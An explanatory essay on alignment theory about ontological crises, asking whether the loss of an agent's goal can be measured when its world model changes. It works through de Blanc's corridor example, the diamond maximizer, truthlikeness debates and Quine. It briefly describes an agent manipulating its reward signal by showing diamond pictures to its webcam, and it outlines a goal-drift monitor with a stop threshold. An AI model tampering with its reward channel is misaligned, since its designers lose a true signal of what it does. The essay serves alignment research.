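# The circularity in measuring how much of a goal is lost when an agent's world model changes

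## What does it mean for a goal to lose content when a world model changes?

A person who gives an artificial agent a goal has to state it in terms of some model of the world. A goal about diamonds, for example, presupposes a model that includes diamonds. If the agent later adopts a better model, the goal needs restating in the new model's terms, and part of it may be lost. Any measure of this loss has to compare the new goal with the old one. That seems to require already knowing which situations in the new model correspond to which in the old one, and this knowledge is most of what a correct translation consists of.

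Computer scientists call such a model an ontology, meaning the set of states or things an agent uses to model the world. Philosophers use the same word for the study of what exists, and Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, warns against confusing the two. A goal over an ontology is usually written as a utility function U, which gives each state a number for how good it is by the agent's goal. The agent then acts to maximize the expected value of U.

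In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare the numbers in a utility function to the wording of a sentence, and take the function's meaning to be the preference ordering it represents. Multiplying every number by ten and adding three changes none of the agent's choices, including its choices between gambles. So a goal loses content only when it loses preferences.

### Moving a goal from one model to another

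De Blanc (2011) named this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. De Blanc imagined programmers who write a utility function by hand, using an ontology they understand, for an agent that will later upgrade or replace that ontology. After the change, the utility function may be undefined for every state the agent now believes in. The agent has to resolve this crisis before it can plan towards its goal.

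Let O₀ be the old ontology and O₁ the new one. The utility function U assigns a number to each state of O₀. To value a state of O₁, the agent needs a translation map φ that sends each state of O₁ to a state of O₀. The map runs from new to old because U is defined only on old states. The agent uses φ to find the corresponding old state, then uses U to find that state's value. The translated goal is this combined function, written U∘φ.

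Sometimes a new state has no single counterpart. In that case φ may return a probability distribution over old states, and the translated value is the average:

(U∘φ)(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U(t)

where s is a new state, t runs over the old states, and φ(t | s) is the probability that φ assigns to t given s. If φ splits s evenly between an old state worth 1 and an old state worth 0, then s is worth one half.

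The formula does not distinguish good choices of φ from bad ones. A map that sends every new state to a single old state still yields a well-formed utility function, but one under which all outcomes are equally good. De Blanc proposed choosing φ by how well it fits the structure of the two models. Formal work still uses maps of this general kind. For example, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a "linear ontology translation", a linear function that turns one ontology's features into another's.

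### Temperature and diamonds

De Blanc gives the example of an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Its utility depends on temperature, and therefore on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. The new ontology may not mention atoms at all, so it is unclear how the agent should score a quantum state.

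A goal may keep its content when a world model changes, since concepts such as temperature survived the quantum revolution largely intact. *Rescuing the utility function*, from Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, argues that although heat turned out to be disordered kinetic energy, someone who valued warmth should go on valuing it under the new description. Pärnpuu also counts the molecular theory of heat among the easy cases, where a "bridge law" ties a term of the old theory to a term of the new. Pain is harder, because many different physical states can amount to the same pain and no single bridge law covers them. The hardest cases are changes like the one from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's, where Pärnpuu follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend in holding that the new concepts bear no logical relation to the old ones, even where the names stay the same. On that view, an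 agent whose goal mentions mass can keep the word but has no guarantee that its meaning will carry over.

The other standard example comes from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*. The task is to build an agent that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The example is appealing because the goal looks precise: count the carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. In the agent's model, a carbon atom is a basic object with the label 6 and a list of the atoms it is bound to. The utility function counts the 6-objects whose list contains exactly four other 6-objects.

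When evidence for nuclear physics arrives, the common-sense response is for the agent to conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, adjust its count accordingly and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and lists a general rule for it as an open problem. It also describes an agent that cannot take this step because it can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of classical atoms. The simplest such hypothesis that fits quantum experiments is an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamond in the universe outside the simulation, behaving exactly as if it cared only about diamond made of fundamental carbon and gave ordinary diamond no value.

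Stating the goal in terms of what the agent perceives might avoid this problem, because the set of possible sensor readings stays the same when the model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, has a goal of this kind, since it maximises the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about changes in the outside world. The reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may seek to manipulate it. For example, an agent that wants to see diamonds can put pictures of diamonds in front of its webcam.

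A commenter on the Arbital article raised a different objection, that the problem is an artefact of the toy example. The commenter argued that diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition straight into the agent's model, which nobody would do with a realistic goal. A system that had learned from experience what a word refers to could use the same learning process again after its model of physics changed. This is a fair point against hand-written goals, but the learning process still ends in some assignment of values to the states of the new model, and one can still ask whether that assignment preserves the old goal.

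### The corridor

The physics examples are hard to calculate with, but de Blanc also gives one small enough to write out in full. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four locations, numbered here from the left. It can step left or right, and if it steps into an end wall, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, so locations 2 and 3 look the same to it. Its goal is to be at the right end, so U is 1 at location 4 and 0 everywhere else.

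Then the agent learns that the corridor has five locations. Where should it stand?

| Location in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees there | left end | neither end | neither end | neither end | right end |
| Value on the right-end reading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value on the fourth-location reading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the goal is to reach the right end, the agent should go to location 5, which de Blanc finds the most plausible answer. If the goal is to reach the fourth location, the agent should stop at location 4, on the grounds that the corridor is longer than expected. De Blanc allows this second answer only by "stretching plausibility a bit" and calls any answer besides these two counterintuitive.

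The old goal does not settle which reading is correct, though most people will agree about which is more natural. In the four-location model, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" are the same place. U assigns a 1 to that place and includes no information about why. Suppose the programmer wanted the agent beside a charging socket three steps from the left wall, and wrote down the right end because, as far as anyone knew, the socket was there. The utility function would have been identical, but the fourth-location reading would now be correct.

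The two readings also require different choices of φ. For the right-end reading, φ sends new location 5 to old location 4 and the other new locations to old locations worth 0. For the fourth-location reading, φ can send new locations 1 to 4 to the old locations with the same numbers, but it must also send new location 5 somewhere. Sending it to old location 4 would make new locations 4 and 5 both worth 1, which matches neither reading. It must go to an old location worth 0, perhaps old location 3, which is one step from the favoured square, as new location 5 is. The old model had no fifth location, so this choice adds information that was not in it.

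### What might go missing

The phrase "lost content" covers several different misfortunes, and a measure that catches one can miss another.

A goal loses content most plainly when the new model cannot express a distinction that the goal relied on. Suppose the corridor had turned out to have only three locations, and the agent's old goal had ranked location 3 above location 2. The new corridor has only one middle square, so whichever old location φ maps it to, the preference for 3 over 2 no longer has two things to rank. Even here, one could dispute that anything was lost, since the agent has just learned that there never were two middle squares. A dropped distinction matters only if some preference depended on it, and plenty can disappear without harm. In Abel and Ho's example, someone planning a drive through a familiar town can leave every bike path out of the model, because no car can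 use one and the best route stays the same.

Trouble can also come from cases that the old goal never ranked. Once the diamond-maker's model contains neutrons, it contains carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The atomic model had no neutrons, so the old utility function doesn't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as a diamond, and any translation has to settle this. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who has always valued whole human minds learns that minds are made of parts, and that chimpanzees have some of these parts, including means-end reasoning and empathy, but have a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Redefining "person" in terms of those parts means deciding how much chimpanzees matter. The new goal here has content that the old one lacked, so "loss" is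 a poor description, but a translation that fills such gaps in a strange way could do as much damage as one that drops something.

A goal can also end up attaching value to the wrong states. Both readings of the corridor give one location a 1 and the other four a 0, so they draw the same number of distinctions. But if the right-end reading is correct, an agent that follows the fourth-location reading spends its time in the wrong location. The agent that cares only about fundamental carbon likewise has a definite goal and pursues it competently, but the goal concerns a universe that probably does not exist. This looks like the most serious failure, but nobody can identify it without some view of which states are the right ones.

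### Why anyone would want a number

With two candidate translations in a five-square corridor, a person can look at both and choose. An agent with a large learned model might face millions of candidates, and a score for how much of the goal each one loses would let the agent or its designers pick the best. Designers could also use the score to set a limit, so that the agent may revise its model freely while the restated goal stays within an agreed distance of the original, but must stop and ask otherwise. Someone auditing an agent after a long period of learning could report the score rather than just an impression that the goal still seems about right.

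Engineers already build similar tools for a related problem. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for language models that repeatedly revise and improve their own work. Its main part is a Goal Drift Index, which combines four kinds of change: in meaning (weight 0.38), in the statistical distribution of outputs (0.29), in structure (0.21) and in vocabulary (0.12). If the index passes 0.44, the run stops. On 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthful question-answering, the average index in each area was between 0.32 and 0.36.

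The index measures drift in what the model writes. A program can directly compare texts from an early cycle and a late one because they are the same kind of thing, but a goal stated over four locations and a goal stated over five are not. The weights also depend on more than the texts, because Sahoo and colleagues fitted them to human judgements of whether drift had occurred.

Any measure of how much of a goal is lost when an agent's ontology changes may depend on a prior decision about how the old and new models correspond. This argument has to be assembled from several literatures, including work on ontological crises, on comparing reward functions, on matching neural networks to simpler algorithms, and on how scientists came to trust thermometers. The blog post *Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025) comes closest to stating it in one place. It argues that a goal keeps a stable meaning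 only with the help of a privileged ontology, an external anchor or an assumed invariance, but it does not discuss how to measure the loss.

A similar argument appears in philosophy. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, asks how a machine could learn a final value, one it holds for its own sake. Learning means correcting oneself against some measure of success. If the machine corrects a supposedly final value against such a measure, then the measure was its real final value, and the value it corrected was only a means. Petersen thinks a machine could avoid this problem by blending a complex final value from many simpler ones. But the difficulty has the same structure in both arguments, since judging one value against another seems to require a further standard, which has to come from somewhere.

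## Why does measuring the loss seem to require the right translation in advance?

The old goal in the corridor is a list of four values, (0, 0, 0, 1), and the new goal must be a list of five. Subtracting one list from the other requires first deciding which entries to pair. Pairing from the left matches the old 1 with new location 4, so an agent that heads for the right end seems to have changed its goal. Pairing from the right matches the old 1 with new location 5, so the same agent seems to have kept its goal perfectly.

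### The argument in five steps

The same trouble arises for any goal and any change of model, according to the following argument.

1. The old goal U gives values to the states of the old ontology O₀, and the new goal U′ gives values to the states of the new ontology O₁.
2. A number for how far U′ departs from U has to compare the values of particular states, so it needs both goals on a common set of states.
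3. Either a translation map φ from O₁ to O₀ or a third description that covers both models must supply this common set.
4. Whoever chooses the map or the third description also fixes which new goal scores zero loss, or comes closest to zero.
5. But people wanted the measure in order to find out which new goal loses least.

If all five steps hold, measuring the loss requires assuming the right translation, so the measurement cannot be used to find that translation. The map or third description, including its correspondences, is the reference ontology of the comparison.

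Summarising each goal separately and comparing the summaries would avoid step 2, but a summary that ignores which states have which values cannot distinguish standing at location 4 from standing at location 5. For example, the old goal favours a quarter of its states, and both readings of the new goal favour a fifth of theirs. A measure based on this share therefore gives the same change, 0.05, for either reading.

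The third description in step 3 needs the same kind of decision as a map, although it sounds more neutral. Suppose the corridor is five metres long and each new location covers one metre. Both goals could then be written as functions of position on the floor. The new model is easy to convert, but converting the old one requires deciding where its four locations lay, and measuring the floor more carefully won't settle that. If each covered a quarter of the corridor, the old goal favoured the last 1.25 metres. The right-end reading differs from it over only 0.25 metres, and the fourth-location reading over 1.75 metres. If each old location covered one metre and the old model left out the last metre, the old goal favoured the stretch from three metres to four. Over the four metres that the old model covered, the fourth-location reading then matches the old goal everywhere, and the right-end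 reading differs from it over one metre.

Critics can dispute steps 2 and 3 of the argument. Someone who compares what the two agents do rather than how they value states denies step 2, because stepping left and stepping right mean the same in both models. Against step 3, critics can reply that a program could compute the map that best fits the structure of the two models, so nobody has to assume one. A theorem might even guarantee that a map exists in some cases. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about their observations but explain those observations with different latent variables (quantities that neither agent observes). They give conditions under which one agent's latent variables must be a function of the other's.

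Step 4 fails if a measure counts only the differences that remain under every acceptable re-description, because the choice of reference would then not affect the score. Step 5 fails if human judges can recognise a faithful translation without a formal standard. One could also accept all five steps but deny that the circularity is a serious problem. Physicists improved their thermometers for a long time without an independent standard of temperature, and perhaps a measure of lost goal content could improve in the same way.

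### Why every translation scores perfectly by its own map

The argument has a short mathematical core. Let d be any rule that takes two utility functions over the new states and gives the distance between them. The argument needs only one thing from d, that every utility function is at distance zero from itself. A divergence measure that uses the map φ then has the form

D_φ(U, U′) = d(U∘φ, U′)

It translates the old goal with φ and measures how far the new goal lies from the result. Now suppose the agent obtained its new goal by using φ in the first place, so that U′ = U∘φ. Then

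D_φ(U, U∘φ) = d(U∘φ, U∘φ) = 0

This holds for any map φ, including one that sends every new state to a single old state and so leaves the agent indifferent between all outcomes. If we use that same map to measure the loss, the result is zero.

The natural remedy is to score the translation with some other map, ψ. The formula becomes

D_ψ(U, U∘φ) = d(U∘ψ, U∘φ)

This number can be large, and it does carry information, but the information is about how far two translators disagree. The true translation, if there is one, appears nowhere in the formula. In the corridor, let d count the new locations to which two goals give different values. The two readings differ at locations 4 and 5, which gives this table:

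| New goal | Loss by the right-end map | Loss by the fourth-location map |
|---|---|---|
| Right-end reading | 0 | 2 |
| Fourth-location reading | 2 | 0 |

The table would look the same if the two readings swapped names throughout, so someone who had only the four numbers could not tell which reading keeps the programmer's goal. If the charging socket was the point of the goal, the right-hand column is the one to use, but we would have to learn that from outside the table.

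Matters get worse when φ may return probabilities. Take any new goal U′ whose values lie between 0 and 1, however strange. Define φ so that each new state s goes to old location 4 with probability U′(s), and otherwise to old location 1. Old location 4 is worth 1 and old location 1 is worth 0, so the translated value of s is

U′(s) · 1 + (1 − U′(s)) · 0 = U′(s)

The map reproduces U′ exactly, so U′ has zero loss. Any goal over finitely many states can be rescaled to fit between 0 and 1 without changing the preferences it represents, so this recipe works for any such goal. Even the goal of standing at the left end counts as a perfect translation of the goal of standing at the right end.

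Most of these maps are bad. The one for the left end matches a place where the agent sees the left wall with a place where it used to see the right wall. That is a good reason to reject the map, but it comes from the agent's sensors, not from the zero. De Blanc's procedure relies on the same kind of evidence, using a computer search for the map that best matched the two corridors' movements and sensor readings. The translated goal gave 1 to the right-hand square and 0 to the others. De Blanc checked this result by noting that it "agrees with our intuitions", and did not compute how much of the goal the translation had lost.

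One can instead carry the new goal back to the old states and compare the two goals there, but this also requires choosing a map, now a map χ from old states to new ones. Suppose χ sends old locations 1, 2 and 3 to the new locations with the same numbers and old location 4 to new location 5. The right-end reading scores zero, as before. But a goal that gives 1 to both new location 4 and new location 5 also scores zero, because χ sends no old location to new location 4 and the comparison leaves that location out. Comparing in this direction therefore puts no constraint on the values the new goal gives to states that the old model lacked.

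### When everyone agrees on the map

Even if everyone accepts the right-end map, the size of a loss still depends on d. Two bad translations are the fourth-location reading and total indifference, which gives 0 to all five locations. If d counts the locations whose values differ from those under the right-end goal, indifference is the smaller loss, because it differs at one location and the fourth-location reading differs at two. If d is instead the average number of steps between the right end and the place where the agent chooses to stand, indifference is the larger loss. The agent with the fourth-location goal stands one step away, while an indifferent agent that is equally likely to stand at any of the five locations is two steps away on average.

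The best-known example of this dependence comes from a debate in the philosophy of science about a different measure, truthlikeness, which is how close a false theory comes to the truth. Most people would agree that "there are nine planets" is closer to the truth than "there are nine billion planets". Karl Popper tried to define truthlikeness without assuming any distance between possible states of the world, by comparing the true and false consequences of each theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that under Popper's definition no false theory is ever closer to the truth than another. Adding a truth to a false theory also adds false consequences, such as the conjunction of that truth with one of the theory's existing errors. Without a distance between states, Popper's definition was too weak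 to rank the cases people cared about.

Tichý proposed a measure that does assume a distance. It describes the world by a few basic features and counts how many of them a theory gets right. Miller objected that the count depends on which features one treats as basic and showed this with a toy example about the weather.

The same example works for goals. Suppose a machine controls the weather, and its designers' ideal is hot, rainy and windy. A state scores one point for each feature it shares with the ideal. Weather is "minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. In this new vocabulary, the ideal is hot, minnesotan and arizonan.

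| State of the weather | Matches with the ideal | The same state in the new vocabulary | Matches with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy, windy | 3 | hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 3 |
| not hot, rainy, windy | 2 | not hot, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 0 |
| not hot, not rainy, windy | 1 | not hot, minnesotan, not arizonan | 1 |
| not hot, not rainy, not windy | 0 | not hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 2 |

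The last three states score 2, 1 and 0 in the ordinary vocabulary and 0, 1 and 2 in the new one. When the weather is hot, "minnesotan" is equivalent to "rainy" and "arizonan" to "windy", so the two counts are equal. When it is not hot, "minnesotan" is equivalent to "dry" and "arizonan" to "still", so the new count gives a point for each of rain and wind that is absent, while the ordinary count gives a point for each that is present. The two counts are equal in six of the eight possible states, and the scores of 2 and 0 are swapped in the other two.

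Suppose the machine's world model changes and two candidate goals emerge, one aiming at cold, rainy, windy weather and the other at cold, dry, still weather. In the ordinary vocabulary, the first goal has one error and the second has three, so the second has lost more of the original. In the new vocabulary, the counts are reversed. Both vocabularies pick out the same eight states and a complete dictionary connects them, so the disagreement is entirely about which differences count, not about the translation.

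Logic alone doesn't show that "minnesotan" is a compound of "hot" and "rainy" rather than a proper feature of the weather. Someone brought up on "hot", "minnesotan" and "arizonan" can correctly define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan", and "windy" as "hot if and only if arizonan". If the weather is both hot and minnesotan, it is rainy, because minnesotan weather is rainy whenever it is hot. If it is neither hot nor minnesotan, "hot" and "rainy" must differ in truth, so it is again rainy. To this speaker, "rainy" is the compound. Each vocabulary has three yes-or-no terms and defines the other's terms by formulas of the same form. A reason to prefer one has to come from elsewhere, such as the view that rain is a real division in nature and minnesotan weather is not.

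The same problem arises without silly words. Suppose a cyclist's goal is to ride at 20 kilometres an hour, and two faulty translations change this to 10 and 40. In kilometres an hour, the slower goal is closer to the original, missing by 10 rather than 20. Many cyclists and runners think in minutes per kilometre, which makes the original goal 3 and the faulty ones 6 and 1.5. Now the faster goal is closer, missing by 1.5 rather than 3. Speed and pace are both natural things to measure. Physicists can similarly write classical mechanics with either position or momentum, alongside mass, as a basic quantity.

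### Tichý's reply and what it costs

Tichý denied that Miller's two vocabularies express the same propositions. If they don't, Miller has not shown that one measure gives two answers about the same thing. Raclavský explains Tichý's reasoning in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*. Tichý treats a proposition as a function that gives each possible world the value true or false, and a possible world as an assignment of true or false to each of a list of basic features. A different list of features yields different worlds, and therefore different propositions.

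A short proof makes this less arbitrary than it sounds. Two states are adjacent if they differ in exactly one basic feature. In the ordinary vocabulary, "hot, rainy, windy" is adjacent to "not hot, rainy, windy". The supposed translations of these states are "hot, minnesotan, arizonan" and "not hot, not minnesotan, not arizonan", which differ in all three features and so are not adjacent. If both pairs named the same two states, those states would be both adjacent and not adjacent, so at least one of the translations must be wrong.

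Raclavský adds that, for Tichý, anyone who introduces "minnesotan" merely as shorthand within the ordinary vocabulary has to spell the word out before counting errors. "Not hot, not minnesotan, not arizonan" then means "not hot, rainy, windy", which contains one error out of three, so Miller's reversal doesn't arise. The reversal arises only if the new words are basic terms of a rival vocabulary, and Tichý holds that such a vocabulary has no exact translation into the old one.

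Raclavský takes seriously the obvious objection that when the weather is hot, rainy and windy, the same water falls and the same air moves whichever words anyone uses. Raclavský replies that a measure of truthlikeness compares a theory with the world as some system of concepts represents it, never with the material world directly, and that no such system is privileged. Miller's demand for a score that stays constant across systems is then like demanding that an object one metre away also be one yard away.

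The comparison with changing units is weaker than it looks, because switching from metres to yards multiplies every distance by the same factor and so never changes which of two objects is further away. Miller's change of vocabulary does change the order, and someone choosing between two translations needs that order. Raclavský also in effect concedes the main point, because his defence makes every score relative to a system of concepts and offers no way to choose the system.

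Miller did not accept the reply. In *Thirty Years of Language Dependence*, Miller describes some writers' reaction to the original proof as flight, and complains that philosophers still use language-dependent definitions as if the objection had little substance. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Miller and Taliga answer Raclavský with an example from mathematics. One can build the theory of partial orderings with either "less than" or "less than or equal to" as the basic term, and define the other from it. Mathematicians treat the two versions as interchangeable. It is hard to believe that they are wrong to do so, as they would be if choosing new basic terms were enough to change the subject.

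The drawback of Tichý's reply is that it leads to incommensurability, meaning that two systems of concepts have no common measure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two groups of weather researchers work in the same circumstances, and each reaches the conclusion that the evidence supports in its own vocabulary. If the truth is hot, rainy and windy, the group that conjectures "not hot, rainy, windy" is close to it, while the group that conjectures "not hot, not minnesotan, not arizonan" is very far from it. No one can say that the groups made the same mistake. By the same reasoning, a version of classical mechanics that takes momentum as basic would be about different things from one that takes position as basic.

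This consequence is especially serious for goals. An agent that merely rewrote its physics with a different set of basic quantities would count as having abandoned every goal it held before, though the measured loss ought to be zero. The corridor example has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a location's identity lies in its relations to other locations, then old location 4 is the place that has a wall on its right and lies three steps from the left end. No new location is the old one, because new location 5 has the wall but lies four steps from the left end, and new location 4 lies three steps from the left end but has no wall on its right. The right-end reading keeps one of the two relations, the fourth-location reading keeps the other, and Tichý's criterion gives no way to weigh them.

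### Quine on what words refer to

These examples are special cases of a general claim that the philosopher W. V. Quine defended. Quine imagined a linguist translating a wholly unknown language without an interpreter. The speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears, and the linguist can safely translate the whole utterance as "there's a rabbit". This does not settle whether the word "gavagai" refers to rabbits or, say, to parts of rabbits that are still attached. The linguist can choose either and adjust the translations of other words so that every complete sentence comes out the same.

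The same trick works with a corridor. Suppose one engineer takes "location 4" to name a square of floor and reads "the agent is at" as "the agent stands on". A colleague takes "location 4" to name the panel of wall beside that square and reads "the agent is at" as "the agent stands beside". They will agree on whether each sentence in the model is true and on everything the agent should do, but disagree about what a location is.

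Quine concluded that reference is relative to a manual of translation, a full set of rules for turning one language into another, and called this ontological relativity. Anyone who says that "gavagai" denotes rabbits has already adopted a manual that translates it as "rabbit". In Quine's terms, steps 3 and 4 of the argument treat φ as a manual of translation, and "this translation lost nothing" makes sense only once we have adopted a manual.

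Quine extended the point to a speaker's own language, since English can be translated into English by rules that swap one set of objects for another. A speaker can avoid the problem by translating every word as itself, so that "rabbit" denotes rabbits, whatever those are. An agent that keeps its world model can likewise take its old goal at face value. Once it replaces the model, the old states are gone, so it can no longer translate every state as itself. The relativity that Quine found in all language therefore matters little until the model changes.

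Quine found this relativity of reference unsurprising. He also held a stronger and far more controversial thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, according to which two manuals could fit everything the speakers do and still give conflicting translations of whole sentences, with nothing to make one manual right and the other wrong. He thought there is nothing more to meaning than the linguist's evidence, so a question the evidence cannot settle has no answer. Some manuals are still better than others because they lead to smoother conversation and more successful negotiation. Quine also expected few practical difficulties, since a linguist assumes that the speakers think much as the linguist does until something suggests otherwise. But he acknowledged that a linguist who does this puts about as much into the translation as they discover.

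### What the argument establishes

Three conclusions are easy to confuse: that any measure of loss is relative to a reference ontology, that using its scores as evidence for a translation is circular, and that there is no fact about how much is lost.

The argument shows that any measure that compares the values of particular states is relative to the choice of map. Such a measure can still be correct and useful, just as a train passenger's speed can be correctly given relative to the train or to the ground. Designers who have already settled on the right-end map can use D_φ to check whether the agent adopted the goal they had in mind. If training left it with the values (0, 0, 0, 0.2, 1), the extra 0.2 at location 4 is a real departure from the right-end goal, and D_φ will detect it. The designers need only state which map and which distance they used.

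Circularity follows under a condition. Suppose someone offers a score of zero as evidence that φ preserved the goal, and computed the score with φ. The score would have been zero if φ had preserved the goal, and it would have been zero if φ had ruined it:

P(score = 0 | φ is right) = P(score = 0 | φ is wrong) = 1

The score is equally likely whether the map that produced it is right or wrong, so by Bayes' theorem it should not change anyone's confidence in that map.

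The distance d(U∘ψ, U∘φ) can be evidence when ψ has support that does not come from φ. Suppose two translators each pick the correct reading of the corridor 80 per cent of the time, make their errors independently, and start with no reason to favour either of the two readings. They are both right with probability 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04, so when they agree, they are right with probability 0.64/0.68, or about 94 per cent. If one had copied the other, their agreement would leave the figure at 80 per cent. But this calculation requires knowing the translators' success rates, and the usual way to learn a translator's success rate is to test it on cases where somebody already knows the answer.

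A fact about the right translation could exist even if the utility function doesn't contain it, so the argument does not show that there is nothing to measure. Showing that would take an extra premise, such as Quine's view that there is no fact about the right translation beyond the evidence a translator can gather. The programmer's reason for choosing the right end, such as the charging socket, is a fact missing from the utility function that the agent could learn by asking. In other cases there may be no such fact. For example, there may be no fact about whether programmers who had never heard of neutrons would have counted carbon-14 diamonds, and so there may be nothing to lose in that part of the goal.

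## Can the best-fitting translation serve as the standard?

A computer can search for the map φ* that best matches the structure of the old and new models. Designers could then measure the loss of a new goal U′ as d(U∘φ*, U′). The search uses neither goal, so nobody can adjust φ* to favour one of them. This appears to answer step 3 of the argument, but whether it works depends on what the calculation assumes.

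### How the search works

De Blanc's procedure applies to models with finitely many states. At each moment the agent sends out a motor symbol such as "step left", the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol such as "right end". For each motor symbol x, a transition matrix Tˣ lists the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A sensor matrix A lists the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. Each column corresponds to one state and sums to 1. In the four-location corridor, for example, the "step left" column for location 3 has a 1 in the row for location 2 and 0s elsewhere.

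The program looks for a pair of maps, φ from new states to old ones and χ from old states to new ones. A good pair lets us use either model in place of the other. To predict the result of a step left in the new corridor, we can translate the agent's new location into an old one with φ, take the step in the old model, and translate the result back with χ. The matrix χT₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. Both models use the same sensor symbols, so sensor readings need no translation back, and A₀φ should be close to A₁. The same conditions apply in the other direction.

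To measure closeness, de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this is

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when p and q are the same, and it grows as q gives less probability to things that p makes likely. If q rules out something that p allows, the divergence is infinite. For two matrices, one adds up the divergences of their columns. The program then tries to make this total as small as possible:

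Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ χT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣχ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁χ)

The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's verbal description, because the printed formula has an extra matrix in each term and the matrix dimensions don't match.

The program finds its maps by hill-climbing, which means that it starts from random values, makes small changes and keeps those that lower the total. This can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. De Blanc's program found several such solutions, and the best result of ten runs was this map:

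| New location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old location according to φ | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |

This map gives the right-end reading. De Blanc could check the result against intuition only because people have an intuition about the ends of corridors. If the old goal had been to stand at location 3, the same map would make new location 4 worth 1 and new location 3 worth about a half. I doubt many people could say whether this is correct.

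The fit is also worse than it looks in the table. A step left from new location 4 leads to new location 3. To predict this through the old model, φ sends new location 4 to old location 3, and the step left leads to old location 2. χ then sends old location 2 to new location 2 with probability 0.715 and to new location 3 with probability 0.270, so the best pair of maps favours the wrong square. This one prediction adds log(1/0.27), or about 1.3, to the total. Some misfit is unavoidable because four states cannot reproduce the movements of five.

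The misfit that remains under the best-fitting translation cannot serve as the measure of loss. It depends only on the two models, so it is the same for an agent with the right goal and an agent with no goal.

### What holds the fit in place

De Blanc requires φ to depend on the structure of the models and not on how anyone labels their states. But the procedure treats the sensor and motor symbols as fixed features of the agent's body and does not cover models that use different ones.

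These fixed symbols rule out the fourth-location reading. That reading maps new location 4, where the agent sees neither end, to old location 4, where it saw the right end. The old model gives zero probability to what the agent sees, so the divergence is infinite. Even a softened map that left a 1 per cent chance of the correct reading would add log 100, or about 4.6, to the divergence for that location alone. If the programmer wanted the agent beside the charging socket, three steps from the left wall, the best-fitting map is wrong about the goal, and a longer search would not help.

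We can see how much the symbols contribute by removing them. Suppose the agent gets a new body along with its new model. The body has two motors, a and b, which move it in opposite directions along the corridor. It also has two lamps, a and b. Lamp a lights up at the end that motor a moves the body towards, and lamp b lights up at the other end. Nobody has recorded which motor is "left". For both motors and lamps, we could pair a with "left" and b with "right", or the other way round.

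Both pairings allow an equally good fit. Let R be the matrix that reverses the order of the new locations, exchanging 1 with 5 and 2 with 4. Reflecting the corridor turns steps to the left into steps to the right, so

T₁(right) = R · T₁(left) · R

Now replace φ with its reflection φR, and χ with Rχ. Under the reversed pairing, the program has to compare T₁(right) with the prediction made through T₀(left), which is

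Rχ · T₀(left) · φR = R · (χT₀(left)φ) · R

This is the original comparison between T₁(left) and χT₀(left)φ, with the rows and columns of both matrices in reverse order. The divergence adds up over rows and columns, so their order makes no difference. The same reasoning covers every other term, and the total is exactly the same. The goal is not:

U∘φ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1)
U∘φR = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The structure of the corridors determines the translation only up to a reflection, so an agent that wanted to stand at the right end can end up wanting to stand at the left end under a translation that fits equally well. The pairing of old and new symbols determines which of the two translations is chosen, so this pairing is the reference ontology of de Blanc's procedure.

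The procedure has a good defence when the agent keeps its body. The same camera responds to the same wall before and after the change of model, which gives the agent a reason to pair the symbols as it does. This is evidence about the world that does not come from φ, so the search is not circular, and its result can support a translation as an independent translator's opinion can.

This support is lost when the agent's instruments also change, which is common because better instruments often lead to better models. De Blanc lists replaced sensors and motors as an open question.

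### Why a round trip proves little

Perhaps we could check a translation by translating back. De Blanc observes that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is roughly true for the old corridor, where location 2 comes back as itself with probability 0.851. It is less true for the new corridor, where location 3 comes back as itself with probability 0.276 and is more likely to come back as location 2 (0.360) or as location 4 (0.355).

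Even a perfect round trip would not show that the translation was right. For the reflected maps, the round trip from old to new and back is

φR · Rχ = φχ

because reversing the order twice restores it. The reflected translation, which sends the agent to the wrong end of the corridor, passes this test exactly as well as the original. A phrasebook that swaps the words for "left" and "right" in both directions has the same property. A traveller who checks it by translating back will find no mistakes, and will then turn the wrong way.

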